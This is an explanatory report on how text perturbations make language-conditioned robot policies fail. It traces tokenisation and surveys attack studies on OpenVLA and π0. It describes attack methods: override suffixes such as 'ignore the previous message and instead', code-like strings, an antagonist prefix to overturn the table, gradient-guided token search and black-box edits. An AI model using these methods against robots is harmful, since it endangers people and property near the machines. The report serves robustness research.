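# Adversarial robustness of instruction tokenisation in language-conditioned robot policies

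## How a robot policy reads an instruction

In robotics, a *policy* is the function that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot observes. A language-conditioned policy also uses a command in ordinary language. Many current policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. Most VLAs were built from language models and take in text the same way.

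A robot policy's network processes an instruction as a sequence of numbers. A tokenizer, a small program that runs before the network, splits the command into *tokens*, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a number. Changing the command, by accident or on purpose, therefore changes the numbers too. A policy's adversarial robustness is the degree to which the robot still completes its task after such a change. Some changes barely affect the policy, while others make it fail, and one common explanation is that the tokenizer is responsible. Judging that explanation requires following the command from the keyboard to the moving arm, because the tokenizer is only the first of several places where changed text could do harm.

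### One command, from keyboard to gripper

A user might give OpenVLA, an open-source policy with seven billion parameters, the instruction "put the bowl on the stove". This is the running example in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere released OpenVLA with the paper *OpenVLA* (2024), and many attack experiments target it.

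*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that OpenVLA first passes the command to the tokenizer of Llama 2, its language model. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. It outputs a short list of integers, which is always the same for the same characters.

Each integer then selects one row of a large table. The row is the token's *embedding*, the vector of numbers the network uses to represent it. The values in this table come from training, unlike the tokenizer's splitting rules.

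The model processes the camera image separately. Two vision networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 vectors, one for each small square patch. A small network called the projector then converts these into vectors of the same size as the word embeddings. After that, the model handles words and image patches alike, as positions in one sequence. The six-word command takes up perhaps six to ten of those positions, compared with 256 for the image.

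The sequence enters the transformer, the stack of layers that makes up most of the model. In each layer, every position collects information from other positions, in proportions the network computes for each input. This operation, called attention, lets the model connect the word "bowl" with the image patches that show a bowl. OpenVLA's attention is causal, which means a position can use information only from positions before it. The actions come last, so they can use information from everything before them, and an extra token in the command can affect whatever follows it.

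OpenVLA then produces seven action tokens. Three set the change in the gripper's position, three set the change in its orientation, and one opens or closes it. After the arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy receives it with the same command.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues write this loop as a recursion. Slightly simplified, it is

s(k+1) = F( s(k), Π(ℓ, g(s(k))) )

where s(k) is the physical state at step k, g is the camera, ℓ is the instruction, Π is the policy and F is the physics of arm and objects. Each k is a *replanning step*, one query of the policy. The states and the pictures change from step to step, while ℓ carries no index. A stray string in the command therefore enters the computation at every replanning step of a *rollout*, the complete attempt at a task from first observation to success or time limit. It also shapes the pictures that later steps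 receive, because they show wherever the earlier actions left the arm.

### Three ways to produce a movement

Policies differ most in the last stage, the action decoder.

OpenVLA represents robot movements as tokens, as it does text. Its developers divided the range of each of the seven action dimensions into 256 equal bins, running from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data so that a few extreme movements would not widen the bins. The 256 bins each needed a token, but the Llama tokenizer reserves only 100 slots for new tokens, so the developers overwrote the 256 least used entries in its vocabulary. The language model generates these action tokens one at a time, as it would generate words, with each conditioned on those before it. This is slow, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports about four actions per second on an A100, a data-centre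 graphics processor.

Flow matching works differently. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and attach an "action expert", a second set of weights with about 300 million. The decoder begins with random noise in the shape of 50 consecutive actions. The network predicts a direction in which to shift the whole block, and the program takes a step of one tenth:

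new block = old block + 0.1 × predicted direction

After ten such steps, the noise has become a *chunk*, a run of actions that the robot can carry out without querying the network again. The model processes the images and the command once per query and keeps the result in memory, so all ten steps use the same encoding of the text. Words and image patches attend to each other in that encoding, so changing a word can alter how π0 represents the image as well as the sentence.

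The successor model keeps this decoder and adds a stage before it. *π0.5* (2025) describes a policy that first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate" for the command "put away the dishes", and then acts on the subtask. With o for the observation, a for the actions and ℓ̂ for the subtask, the probability splits into two factors:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The first factor does not contain ℓ, so a damaged command can affect the motors only by changing the subtask text. Generating that text might filter out some of the damage, or it might turn a small error into a fluent instruction for the wrong task. The paper describes this scheme for mobile robots tidying homes, and a version tuned for a benchmark may not include the subtask stage.

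The third method, direct regression, is the simplest. Kim and colleagues rebuilt OpenVLA as OpenVLA-OFT ("optimized fine-tuning"). They feed the transformer a row of empty placeholders for the actions, let all positions attend to one another, and replace the vocabulary output with a small network that returns plain numbers. Training minimises the L1 error, the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated values. One pass yields eight actions of seven numbers each, and the robot carries out all eight before the next query. OpenVLA-OFT generates actions about 26 times as fast as the original OpenVLA and reads the command one-eighth as often, so a rollout of 240 movements takes 30 queries instead of 240.

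These designs are still current. *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026), a robustness benchmark, evaluates seven public policies. Among them, OpenVLA-OFT uses regression, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use flow matching, and CogACT uses diffusion, a close relative of flow matching that also works by removing noise in steps. Another of the seven, UniVLA, predicts abstract "latent actions" and translates them into robot commands.

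Some policies outside the VLA family never pass the command's tokens to the main network. *Efficient Diffusion Transformer Policies with Mixture of Expert Denoisers for Multitask Learning* (Reuss, Pari et al., 2024) presents MoDE, which sends the instruction through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder is frozen, meaning that robot training does not change its weights, and it compresses the whole sentence into a single goal vector. An inserted string can change that vector but cannot add positions to the policy's input. How far the vector moves depends on CLIP, whose training data did not include this robot's commands.

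A network can receive an instruction without using it. Kim and colleagues found that policies on ALOHA, a real two-armed robot, tended to rely on coincidental visual cues and neglect the command. They addressed this with FiLM, which averages the word embeddings and uses the result to scale and shift the visual features inside the vision network. Without FiLM, the robot approached the object named in the command 33% of the time, the rate expected from random choice in those tasks. In any robustness test, a policy that ignores its instruction will appear stable when the instruction is garbled.

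### Learning from demonstrations

All these policies learn mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task, a recorder stores the images and movements, and each recording gets a written instruction. Training then adjusts the weights θ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log πθ(a | o, ℓ) over the demonstrations

The policy is conditioned on the instruction but isn't trained to predict it. OpenVLA's training loss, for instance, is computed only on the action tokens. Nothing in the objective teaches a policy to notice that a command is garbled, and a regression or flow-matching decoder has no output for "unclear instruction", so it returns movements for any text. The demonstrations don't determine what those movements will be for a string unlike any in the training data.

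Most of the evidence on this subject comes from one simulated test bed. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 household tasks to study how robots learn one skill after another. VLA researchers have since adopted four suites of ten tasks each as a general benchmark, with a simulated Franka Panda arm and 50 human demonstrations per task. The simulator counts a rollout as a success if the final scene meets certain logical conditions, for example that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside it, regardless of how smoothly or efficiently the robot moved. The *success rate* is the share of rollouts that meet the conditions, and the *failure rate* is the rest.

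The table gives the success rates that Kim and colleagues list for unaltered commands, in per cent.

| Suite | What differs between its tasks | Sample task | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the target bowl stands | Put one of two identical bowls, picked out by its location, on the plate | 84.7 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
| Object | Which object to move | "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" | 88.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
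| Goal | What to do in one fixed scene | "put the bowl on the stove" | 79.2 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Long | Scene, objects and goal, over more steps | Turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it | 53.7 | 85.2 | 94.5 |

The comparison is not quite even, since π0 and OpenVLA-OFT had a second camera on the wrist and could also use the robot's own joint readings. More important for robustness, a failure rate under attack means little without the rate on clean instructions, because a policy can fail nearly half of its Long tasks even with perfect wording. Small differences in failure rate also mean little. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran one OpenVLA-OFT configuration twice from the same 500 starting positions, and 4% of the episodes ended differently. They estimated that the smallest effect such a paired comparison can detect is 2.6 percentage points.

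The suites also differ in how much a policy needs the instruction to identify the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that one scene in the Goal suite supports all ten goals, so the policy can only tell which one applies from the instruction. In the Object suite, each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects, so a policy could in principle recognise the task from the picture. The Spatial tasks share a single goal and differ only in the initial placement. The effect of damaged text should therefore be clearest in Goal, and an average over all four suites can hide it.

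The instructions in these suites do not vary. Li and colleagues note that each released checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights, was typically fine-tuned on exactly ten instructions, one per task, and that the standard evaluation repeats them character for character. The exact string on which a policy learned a task is its *training instruction*. OpenVLA's developers discarded the 72 of 500 Goal suite demonstrations that failed on replay, which left an average of about 43 per task, all with the same instruction within each task. Some checkpoints are trained on more than ten instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), for example, uses an official OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint tuned on all four suites together, for a total of forty. Even then, a high benchmark score gives almost no information about how the policy would handle an instruction outside that set.

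In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies given an encoding of the full task description did no better than policies given an encoding of the task's ID. Their networks were much smaller than today's VLAs, so the result may not carry over. But when each task has a single fixed sentence, that sentence can serve as a label, and nothing in training requires the network to use its meaning.

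### Ways of changing the text, and who can make them

Researchers use different methods to generate changes to a command, and results from one method are hard to compare with results from another.

Accidental noise includes typing slips, odd capitals, and letters that a scanner misreads. Li and colleagues include a set of commands with typos and irregular casing among their reworded commands. They label the set "adversarial", although nobody chose the typos for the harm they do to a particular policy. Tests with this kind of noise estimate what an ordinary careless user would run into.

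A person can also write the added text by hand and attach it to an otherwise correct instruction. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) place some strings after the command (a *suffix*) and others before it (a *prefix*). One suffix opens with "ignore the previous message and instead", another is a fragment of fake program code, and one prefix tells the model to act as an antagonist whose aim is to overturn the table. Yan and colleagues call the code suffix a "tokenization bypass" and say they designed it to disrupt the tokenizer's stability. This is the plainest version of the tokenizer explanation, but the name describes the intended effect and isn't evidence of what the tokenizer did. They use the same strings for every task, so the outcome depends a good deal on what the experimenter wrote.

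To search for harmful edits, a program proposes many small changes to an instruction, tests them against the policy and keeps those that do the most damage. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give "put the bowl on the staove" as the kind of edit their search may use. It looks like an ordinary typo to a reader. But a typo selected from many candidates approximates the worst case, so its success does not show how often a random typo would do the same.

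The search method depends on the attacker's access to the model. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, which indicate how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each number of each embedding. Yan and colleagues use the gradients to find the most sensitive token in the command, then try replacements at that position. With *black-box* access, the attacker has only the model's outputs. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SABER* that this is the realistic case for many deployed robots, because outsiders can only give them commands and watch the rollouts. Their attack program edits single characters or whole tokens, or adds clauses, and learns from whether the robot then fails.

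The two kinds of access are not fully separate in practice. Access to a model's internals helps an attacker only while composing the text, because the finished attack is a typed command. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work that optimised prompts on one model and transferred them to others. OpenVLA's weights are public, so anyone can compose a string with full access to that model and then try it on a robot whose internals are secret.

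All of these changes are made after the policy has been trained, without altering the policy itself. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, an attacker plants a trigger phrase in the training data so that the policy misbehaves whenever the phrase appears.

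## How inserted characters change the tokens

Typos, handwritten suffixes and edits found by search all change the list of tokens a policy receives. The number of added characters is a poor guide to how much the list changes. Because of how tokenizers build their vocabularies, inserting a single letter in the middle of a word can change the list more than adding a whole word at the end of the instruction.

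### How a tokenizer splits words

Most language models split text into *subwords*, the mixture of whole words and pieces that Llama 2's tokenizer produces. A tokenizer that gave each English word its own number would have no number for a misspelling, and working letter by letter would make every text several times longer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 existing tokenizers. Thirteen of them needed between 1.14 and 1.75 tokens per English word. The other, ByT5, encodes each byte separately (for plain English, each character) and needed 4.40.

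The usual method for building a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). A program takes a large body of text, splits it into words at the spaces, and splits the words into characters. It then merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. That size is 32,000 entries for Llama 2 and about 256,000 for Gemma 2. Because merges depend on frequency, common strings get their own entries. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, a tokenizer built from web pages is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one built from edited prose.

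When someone types a command, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. Suppose that four of them are these (an invented list, since a real one is far longer):

1. s + t → st
2. v + e → ve
3. st + o → sto
4. sto + ve → stove

The word "stove" starts as five letters, and the four merges turn it into one token. In "staove", the first two merges still work and give st, a, o, ve. The third merge joins "st" to "o", but the extra "a" separates them, so merging stops at four tokens. Puthumanaillam and colleagues, whose search program found this typo, report that π0.5 receives it as pieces like these.

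Many tokenizers, including Gemma 2's, also have an entry for each of the 256 possible bytes, so they can encode any character. A policy with such a tokenizer never rejects a command as unreadable. The tokenizer of mBERT, an older model, lacks these byte entries and can replace a whole word with a single "unknown" token if the word contains a character missing from its vocabulary.

### One typo, position by position

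π0.5 receives the command inside a template. Physical Intelligence publishes its code as openpi, and a copy on Hugging Face, *pi0 / src /openpi /models /tokenizer.py*, shows the format. With made-up numbers for the robot's state, the text reads:

Task: put the bowl on the stove, State: 131 94 …; Action:

The numbers are readings of the robot's own state, which the program rounds to one of 256 levels and writes as text. If every ordinary word and punctuation mark is one token, the typo has the following effect.

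| Position, counting from "put" | Correct command | With "staove" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | put, the, bowl, on, the | put, the, bowl, on, the |
| 6 | stove | st |
| 7 | , | a |
| 8 | State | o |
| 9 | : | ve |
| 10 | start of the state readings | , |
| 11 | state readings continue | State |

The first five tokens select the same rows of the embedding table as before, so their vectors are identical. Four vectors learned from other words replace the vector for "stove". Every token after the typo keeps its vector but moves three places later. Llama and Gemma models encode position so that attention between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. The state readings are as far from one another as before, but three places farther from "put" and "bowl".

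Inserted characters can also change how later layers encode the words they leave intact. In OpenVLA, each position can use only earlier ones, so the words before an insertion keep the same vectors in every layer. A suffix therefore leaves the encoding of the correct command intact and can affect the robot's actions only through later positions, including the action tokens. A prefix can change the encoding of every word after it. In π0, attention runs in both directions, so a typo in "stove" can also change the encoding of "bowl" earlier in the command.

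*Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of how little a word's vector resembles those of its pieces, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Assignment" scored 0.21 against "assign" and "ment", and "import" scored 0.13 against "im" and "port". These scores are low but not negligible, since two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would typically score about 0.02 above or below zero. Unlike "staove", both examples are correctly spelled words that split at sensible places.

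Even when the embeddings of the new tokens are far from that of the original, later layers can combine "st", "a", "o" and "ve" into something close to "stove" if the model has learned to handle misspellings. Language models see misspellings in web text during training, but fine-tuning a policy on ten fixed sentences adds no such examples.

### Whether the splitting does the damage

The tokenizer explanation predicts that models with different tokenizers should differ in how well they withstand typos. Altıntaş and colleagues tested this on language models, without robots. They trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture, the same starting values and the same mix of training text, and gave each a different tokenizer. The models then answered easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, in clean and altered versions. The score is the relative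 drop in accuracy:

drop = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be less robust to noise, because one wrong character breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar ones. Their example is "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". Llama 3.2's tokenizer has a single token for the correct word but splits the typo into "do", "ct" and "ro". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the typo into "doct" and "ro". ByT5 splits both spellings into the same six letters, with the last two swapped in the typo.

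Their English results give this only weak support:

| Relative drop in English, % | ByT5 | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 17 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Neighbouring key pressed | 19 | 12 | 17 | 18 |
| Character deleted | 9 | 17 | 16 | 13 |

ByT5, the byte-level model, did worse than the Llama 3.2 model on typos and keyboard slips, and better only on deleted characters. These differences are small for the amount of data. The English part of the benchmark has 1,180 questions across 42 kinds of change, or about 28 per kind, so one question can move a score by three or four points. ByT5's advantage is clearer in Turkish, where its drop from keyboard slips was 13%, compared with an average of 24%, but the robot benchmarks use English. Gemma 2's tokenizer, a close relative of the one in π0, was near the average throughout.

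Some spelling errors do harm without splitting a word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the 14 models got it wrong, although both words are whole tokens. The error replaced one valid token with another, so a tokenizer that never split words would not have prevented it.

The tokenizer made a much larger difference with styled text. Unicode contains alphabets of circled, full-width and script letters that people can read easily. On English questions written in such letters, 13 of the models lost between 58% and 67% of their accuracy. The model with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual language model, lost only 9%, because that tokenizer converts styled letters to plain ones before it splits the text. The difference came from this cleaning step, not from the choice of subwords.

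Chai and colleagues took questions from four standard tests, including mathematics and programming, and either shuffled neighbouring characters or tokens, or added, deleted and replaced them at random. Models generally performed better with shuffled tokens than with shuffled or altered characters. Shuffling tokens changes their order but leaves them largely intact, while altering characters replaces familiar tokens with unfamiliar ones. This suggests that unfamiliar tokens reduce a language model's performance more than misplaced ones.

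The two studies differ on how much larger models help. Chai and colleagues found that size helps, but every model still lost accuracy under character noise. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with the same tokenizer, and the average drop changed little (26%, 26% and 22%). Most VLAs are within or near that size range, so there is little reason to expect scale alone to protect them.

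### Four effects of an inserted string

A longer insertion, such as the suffixes that Yan and colleagues wrote, can change the tokenised command in four ways at once. An experiment that reports only the fall in success measures the combined effect of these changes.

An inserted string adds its own token vectors to the sequence. At about 1.2 tokens per word, an eight-word clause of forty characters adds roughly ten. A random string of the same length could add two or three times as many, because few of the tokeniser's learned merges apply to it. Random and ordinary text of equal length can therefore change the policy's input by different amounts.

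BPE normally learns its merges within words, so a suffix added after a space doesn't change how the original words are tokenised. If the suffix touches a word, or removes a space, the tokeniser splits the affected text again. Altıntaş and colleagues show this with the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"), which mBERT's tokeniser keeps as two whole words. Moving the space by one letter, to "güns ayısı", produces four pieces.

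A prefix can also change the token for the word that follows it. Many tokenizers store a word with a space before it and the same word without one as different tokens, so "Put" may get a new token ID when it is no longer the first word of the input. π0.5's template avoids this because "Task:" and a space always come before the command.

Added tokens can push an instruction past the tokeniser's length limit. In another copy of the openpi code, `openpi-oft/src/openpi/models/tokenizer.py` sets a default limit of 48 tokens, which in the π0 format includes a marker at the beginning and a line break at the end. The program fills unused places with padding that the network ignores. If the text is too long, it truncates the token list and logs a warning.

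A six-word command leaves about forty token positions free, and one random string could fill them. If the program cuts the end of the list, as truncation usually does, a long suffix loses its own last tokens and the closing line break. A long prefix pushes the command itself past the limit, and the robot then fails because it never received the instruction. In the π0.5 format, the state readings come after the command and also count towards the limit, so they would be cut first. The limit is a setting, and the warning message includes advice to raise it, so tests of the same string on policies with different limits may not be comparable.

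Inserted text can change the command's position relative to the prompt template. When a policy is fine-tuned on one fixed sentence per task, the template text after the command always follows the same last word at the same position. Any suffix separates that word from the template text. Even "please" puts a new word before the closing line break in π0, or before "State" in π0.5. A prefix keeps the end of the command next to the template text but moves the whole command to later positions.

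The code also limits what an attacker can do at this boundary. It treats the closing line break in the π0 format as a "start of answer" token and adds it separately. Before that, it strips spaces and line breaks from both ends of the typed text and replaces any remaining line breaks and all underscores with spaces. In this code, a trailing line break therefore has no effect on π0, and a user cannot forge the marker by typing one. Strings that imitate program code also lose their underscores, so the policy may not receive exactly the text the experimenter wrote. However, the cleaning does not remove words that belong to the template, so a suffix containing ", State:" would closely resemble the real boundary between command and state.

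OpenVLA adds a further risk by reusing rare text entries in its vocabulary as action tokens. If the tokenizer still maps the old strings to those entries, a command containing one of these strings would include a token that the model uses for arm movement. Strings of ordinary letters and digits are unlikely to produce such a token by accident, but a search program that picks replacements from the whole vocabulary could easily select one unless the experimenter excludes those entries.

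Simple controls can separate some of these effects. Replacing a random string with familiar words that have the same number of tokens would keep length and position the same, so the main difference would be the unfamiliar tokens. Comparing a suffix with and without a space before it would show how much the re-splitting contributes.

### The tokenizer's own share

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá et al., 2020) compared tokenizers in agents that act on instructions. The agents learned by reinforcement learning in a simulated room, with commands from rigid templates such as "Find a flag" and "Put a mug on the tray". People typed the test commands freely and made mistakes.

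Two of the agents differed only in how they tokenised text. One gave each whole word its own number, so a misspelled word was entirely new to it. The other used WordPiece, a subword method similar to BPE, so it could still recognise parts of the word. Neither had any language training beyond the templates.

| Success, % | Whole words | WordPiece | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object, human commands | 61 | 66 | 50 |
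| Placing an object, human commands | 36 | 42 | 17 |
| Placing, with a synonym for the object to move | 48 | 30 | 17 |
| Placing, with a synonym for the destination | 9 | 24 | 17 |

WordPiece did better on both sets of human commands. Each score comes from 1,000 episodes, so the sampling error of each difference is about two points, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to which episodes were sampled. But the human commands also contained new wordings, and WordPiece did much worse when the only change was a synonym for the object to move, such as "cup" for "mug". Splitting words into pieces helped with messy typing but did not make the agent robust to changed language in general.

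Training on typos mattered at least as much as the choice of tokeniser. Hill and colleagues also trained versions of the whole-word and WordPiece agents on commands in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbouring key. On the finding task, the whole-word agent then reached 70% and the WordPiece agent 69%, so this training removed the advantage of subwords. On the placing task, WordPiece stayed ahead, at 56% against 45%.

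The agent that broke words into pieces coped better with human typing, because the other agent lost misspelled words altogether. This is the opposite of what a simple version of the tokenizer explanation would suggest. However, the agents differed in more than how they split words, since each learned its own vectors and behaviour from the start.

A direct test would keep the trained policy and the characters fixed and change only how the characters are split into tokens. For example, the policy could receive "stove" once as a single token and once as "st", "o" and "ve". If success fell as far as it does with "staove", the split would be to blame, but if the robot still found the stove, the harm would have to come from the added letter. Altıntaş and colleagues cite tests of this kind on language models by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), who found that unusual splits of the same text can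 preserve its meaning for a model and still evade its safety training. The attacks on VLAs described so far change the characters and the split together, so they do not show how much of the damage comes from the tokenizer.

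## Random code-like strings added to a correct command

Yan and colleagues applied the tokenizer explanation to a robot policy. In the VLA-Fool attack suite, they added code-like strings to the end of correct commands, and a fine-tuned OpenVLA failed in 82% of rollouts, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. They interpreted this as a basic weakness in the model's "tokenization and embedding stability". OpenVLA fails far less often on clean commands, so the added text probably caused most of these failures. It is much less clear whether the tokenizer contributed, and later measurements on OpenVLA and two other policies are evidence that it did not.

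### Failures with the code suffix

The example string in the paper opens with an HTML script tag and continues `print 100101; ignore all`. The experiment did not include unaltered commands, so the baseline comes from *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenVLA on unaltered LIBERO commands with 150 rollouts for each rate. The table subtracts these baseline failure rates from the failure rates with the code suffix. The last column divides the difference by the baseline success rate to give the share of normally successful rollouts that the suffix caused to fail.

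| Suite | Failure with code suffix, % | Count that fits | Clean failure, % | Excess, points | Clean successes lost, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.05 | 29 of 42 | 14.7 | 54 | 64 |
| Object | 76.67 | 23 of 30 | 12.7 | 64 | 73 |
| Goal | 100 | 42 of 42 | 22.5 | 78 | 100 |
| Long | 83.33 | 20 of 24 | 48.3 | 35 | 68 |
| Average | 82.26 | | 24.6 | 58 | |

About 58 of the 82 points are therefore excess failures. Using the OpenVLA rates that Kim and colleagues list would change each suite's excess by at most two points. Long has the smallest excess because OpenVLA fails nearly half of those tasks even without the suffix, but the suffix eliminated about as large a share of the successes there as on Spatial. It eliminated every success on Goal, the suite that depends most on the instruction.

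Yan and colleagues report an average of 83.33% in their text, but their table lists 82.26%, which is the correct average of the four suite figures. The higher number is the result for the Long suite and probably appears in the text by mistake.

In the rollouts described for code-like strings, the arm closed its gripper out of line with the object, let go too early or wandered. It made unstable or irrelevant movements after the "ignore the previous message" suffix, and wrong or reversed ones after the misleading prefix. These examples are illustrative and have no counts, so they don't show whether code causes a different kind of failure from English.

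### How far the numbers can be trusted

The paper states that each task had five trials. With ten tasks, each suite would have 50 rollouts and every percentage would be a multiple of two, so the reported 69.05% would not be possible. Nearly all the text results are consistent with 42 rollouts on Spatial and Goal, 30 on Object and 24 on Long.

Samples of this size leave wide margins. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n trials, is

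( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. For 29 failures in 42 rollouts, p is 0.690 and the formula becomes (0.736 ± 0.147) / 1.091, or roughly 54% to 81%. The same calculation gives 59% to 88% for Object, 64% to 93% for Long and 92% to 100% for Goal. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because rollouts of the same task resemble one another. Even so, all four intervals lie well above the clean failure rates.

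The borrowed baseline is a weaker point. Yan and colleagues state a limit of 200 control steps per rollout. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), OpenVLA had up to 520 steps on the Long suite and still succeeded in only 51.6% of 500 clean rollouts. A strict limit of 200 should have pushed failures on Long above the usual 48%. Yet two of the VLA-Fool conditions produced fewer failures than that, so the limit may not have applied to Long, or the 24 rollouts may have come from easier tasks. The choice of tasks could matter a great deal, since clean success ranged from 12% for putting both moka pots on the stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy.

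The other VLA-Fool conditions offer a rough check on the borrowed clean failure rates. If no attack helps the robot, the clean failure rate cannot be much higher than the lowest rate under any attack, including attacks on the camera image. That lowest rate is 14% on Spatial and 19% on Goal, close to the borrowed figures. On Long it is 33%, so the excess there may be nearer 50 points than 35. On Object it is 43%, so the clean rate in that setup could have been well above 13%, and the excess could be as small as about 33 points instead of 64.

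### Other changes to the text

Yan and colleagues ran seven more text attacks on the same policy. Two are handwritten insertions, and the other five use gradients to choose replacement tokens, a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Four of the GCG attacks restrict the replacements to one kind of change in meaning and require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one.

| Change to the command | Average failure, % | Excess over 24.6%, points |
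|---|---|---|
| Code-like suffix | 82.3 | 58 |
| Gradient-guided tokens, no restriction on meaning | 79.2 | 55 |
| Vague reference, such as "the one" for "the black bowl" | 74.1 | 50 |
| "Ignore the previous message" suffix | 71.3 | 47 |
| Changed or weakened attribute, such as blue for red | 56.4 | 32 |
| Negation or comparison, such as "second smallest" for "smallest" | 52.3 | 28 |
| Misleading prefix | 40.5 | 16 |
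| Blurred location or quantity, such as "near" for "between" | 39.9 | 15 |

The averages for negation and blurred location don't match their own suite figures, which give 50.9% and 42.6%. Neither correction changes the order much.

A string typed by someone without access to the model did about as much damage as one found by a search using the model's gradients. The three-point difference is far too small to show which string was more damaging.

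Some of the restricted edits change what the robot is told to do. If the edited command names a blue object instead of a red one, or tells the robot not to open a drawer, a robot that follows it counts as a failure, as does one that obeys a prefix telling it to overturn the table. The failure rate therefore cannot distinguish a policy that obeyed the new text from one that the text confused. Failures caused by a string of pure gibberish are easier to interpret because the string contains no instruction to obey.

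The prefix had the largest effect on Object, where the failure rate was 63%. The rate was 24% on Spatial and 33% on Goal, each about ten points above the clean rate. The table gives 41.47% for Long, almost certainly a misprint for 41.67% (10 of 24), because only that value reproduces the printed average. This is about seven points below the clean failure rate of 48.3%, but the prefix is unlikely to have helped the robot. The interval for 10 of 24 runs from 24% to 61%, so the result is compatible with no effect.

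### The claim about the tokenizer

Yan and colleagues attribute the code suffix's effect to its "high-entropy tokens". A random string has high entropy, or unpredictability, because each character gives little help in guessing the next. They say such tokens destabilise the tokenizer, corrupt the sequence of embeddings and so lead to wrong actions.

A tokenizer always splits the same characters the same way, so the first step cannot literally happen. Adding a suffix after a space also doesn't change the original command's tokens or, in OpenVLA, their encoding. A looser version of the claim, that the network handles the additional tokens badly because they are unusual, could be true, but it concerns the network's training rather than the tokenizer.

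The sample string is also a poor test of random text, because only its digits look random. "Script", "print", "ignore" and "all" are common words that appear often in the web pages and program code language models are trained on. "Ignore all" also means roughly the same thing as the "ignore the previous message" suffix, so the code condition overlaps slightly with the English one.

The English suffix produced an excess of 47 points, compared with 58 for the code. Ordinary words therefore reproduce about four-fifths of the effect, and the oddness of the code tokens could explain at most the remaining 11 points. With about 138 rollouts per condition, the margin of error on that difference is about ±10 points. On Spatial, the two suffixes had identical failure rates. The experiment did not match the suffixes for length in characters or tokens, so length could also contribute to the 11-point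 difference.

The paper's other evidence is that, on the Spatial suite, attacks succeeded more often when the altered instruction was less similar in meaning to the original. Yan and colleagues measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. But nearly any added text lowers this similarity, so length, strangeness and change of meaning all rise together across the eight text attacks. If anything, a link between sentence meaning and attack success favours an explanation in which the tokenizer has no special role.

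Moskalenko and colleagues found the opposite pattern for irrelevant English phrases, which hurt performance more the closer they were to a robot command. Both findings can be true, because they compared only the added text with the command, while the Sentence-BERT scores measured the similarity of the whole altered instruction to the original. Still, a code fragment is very unlike a robot command, so based on their pattern one would have expected it to have a mild effect.

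### Random strings in other policies

A better test came from an overlapping group of researchers. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, ran three policies on LIBERO with a clean condition and with strings that contain no English at all, such as "NbrnTP 3fAbnFbmO HnKYa XRvj7". They list the success of each policy after a protective retraining, along with the gain over the original. Subtracting the gain gives the original policy's success:

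| Success, % | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean command | 70.25 | 96.5 | 89.75 |
| Random string after the command | 25.75 | 93 | 39 |
| Random string before the command | 54 | 95.5 | 54.5 |
| English order to ignore the instructions, after | 36 | 1.75 | 68.75 |
| English order to ignore the instruction, before | 54 | 1.5 | 52.5 |
| Stray symbols and spaces inside the command | 57.5 | 86.25 | 54 |
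| Letters replaced by look-alikes such as å | 44.25 | 91 | 86.75 |

The percentages are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 rollouts for each. The random suffix lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 44.5 points. This is less than the 58-point drop in VLA-Fool, but it comes from a proper comparison within one experiment. It confirms that a meaningless string can turn most of this policy's successes into failures.

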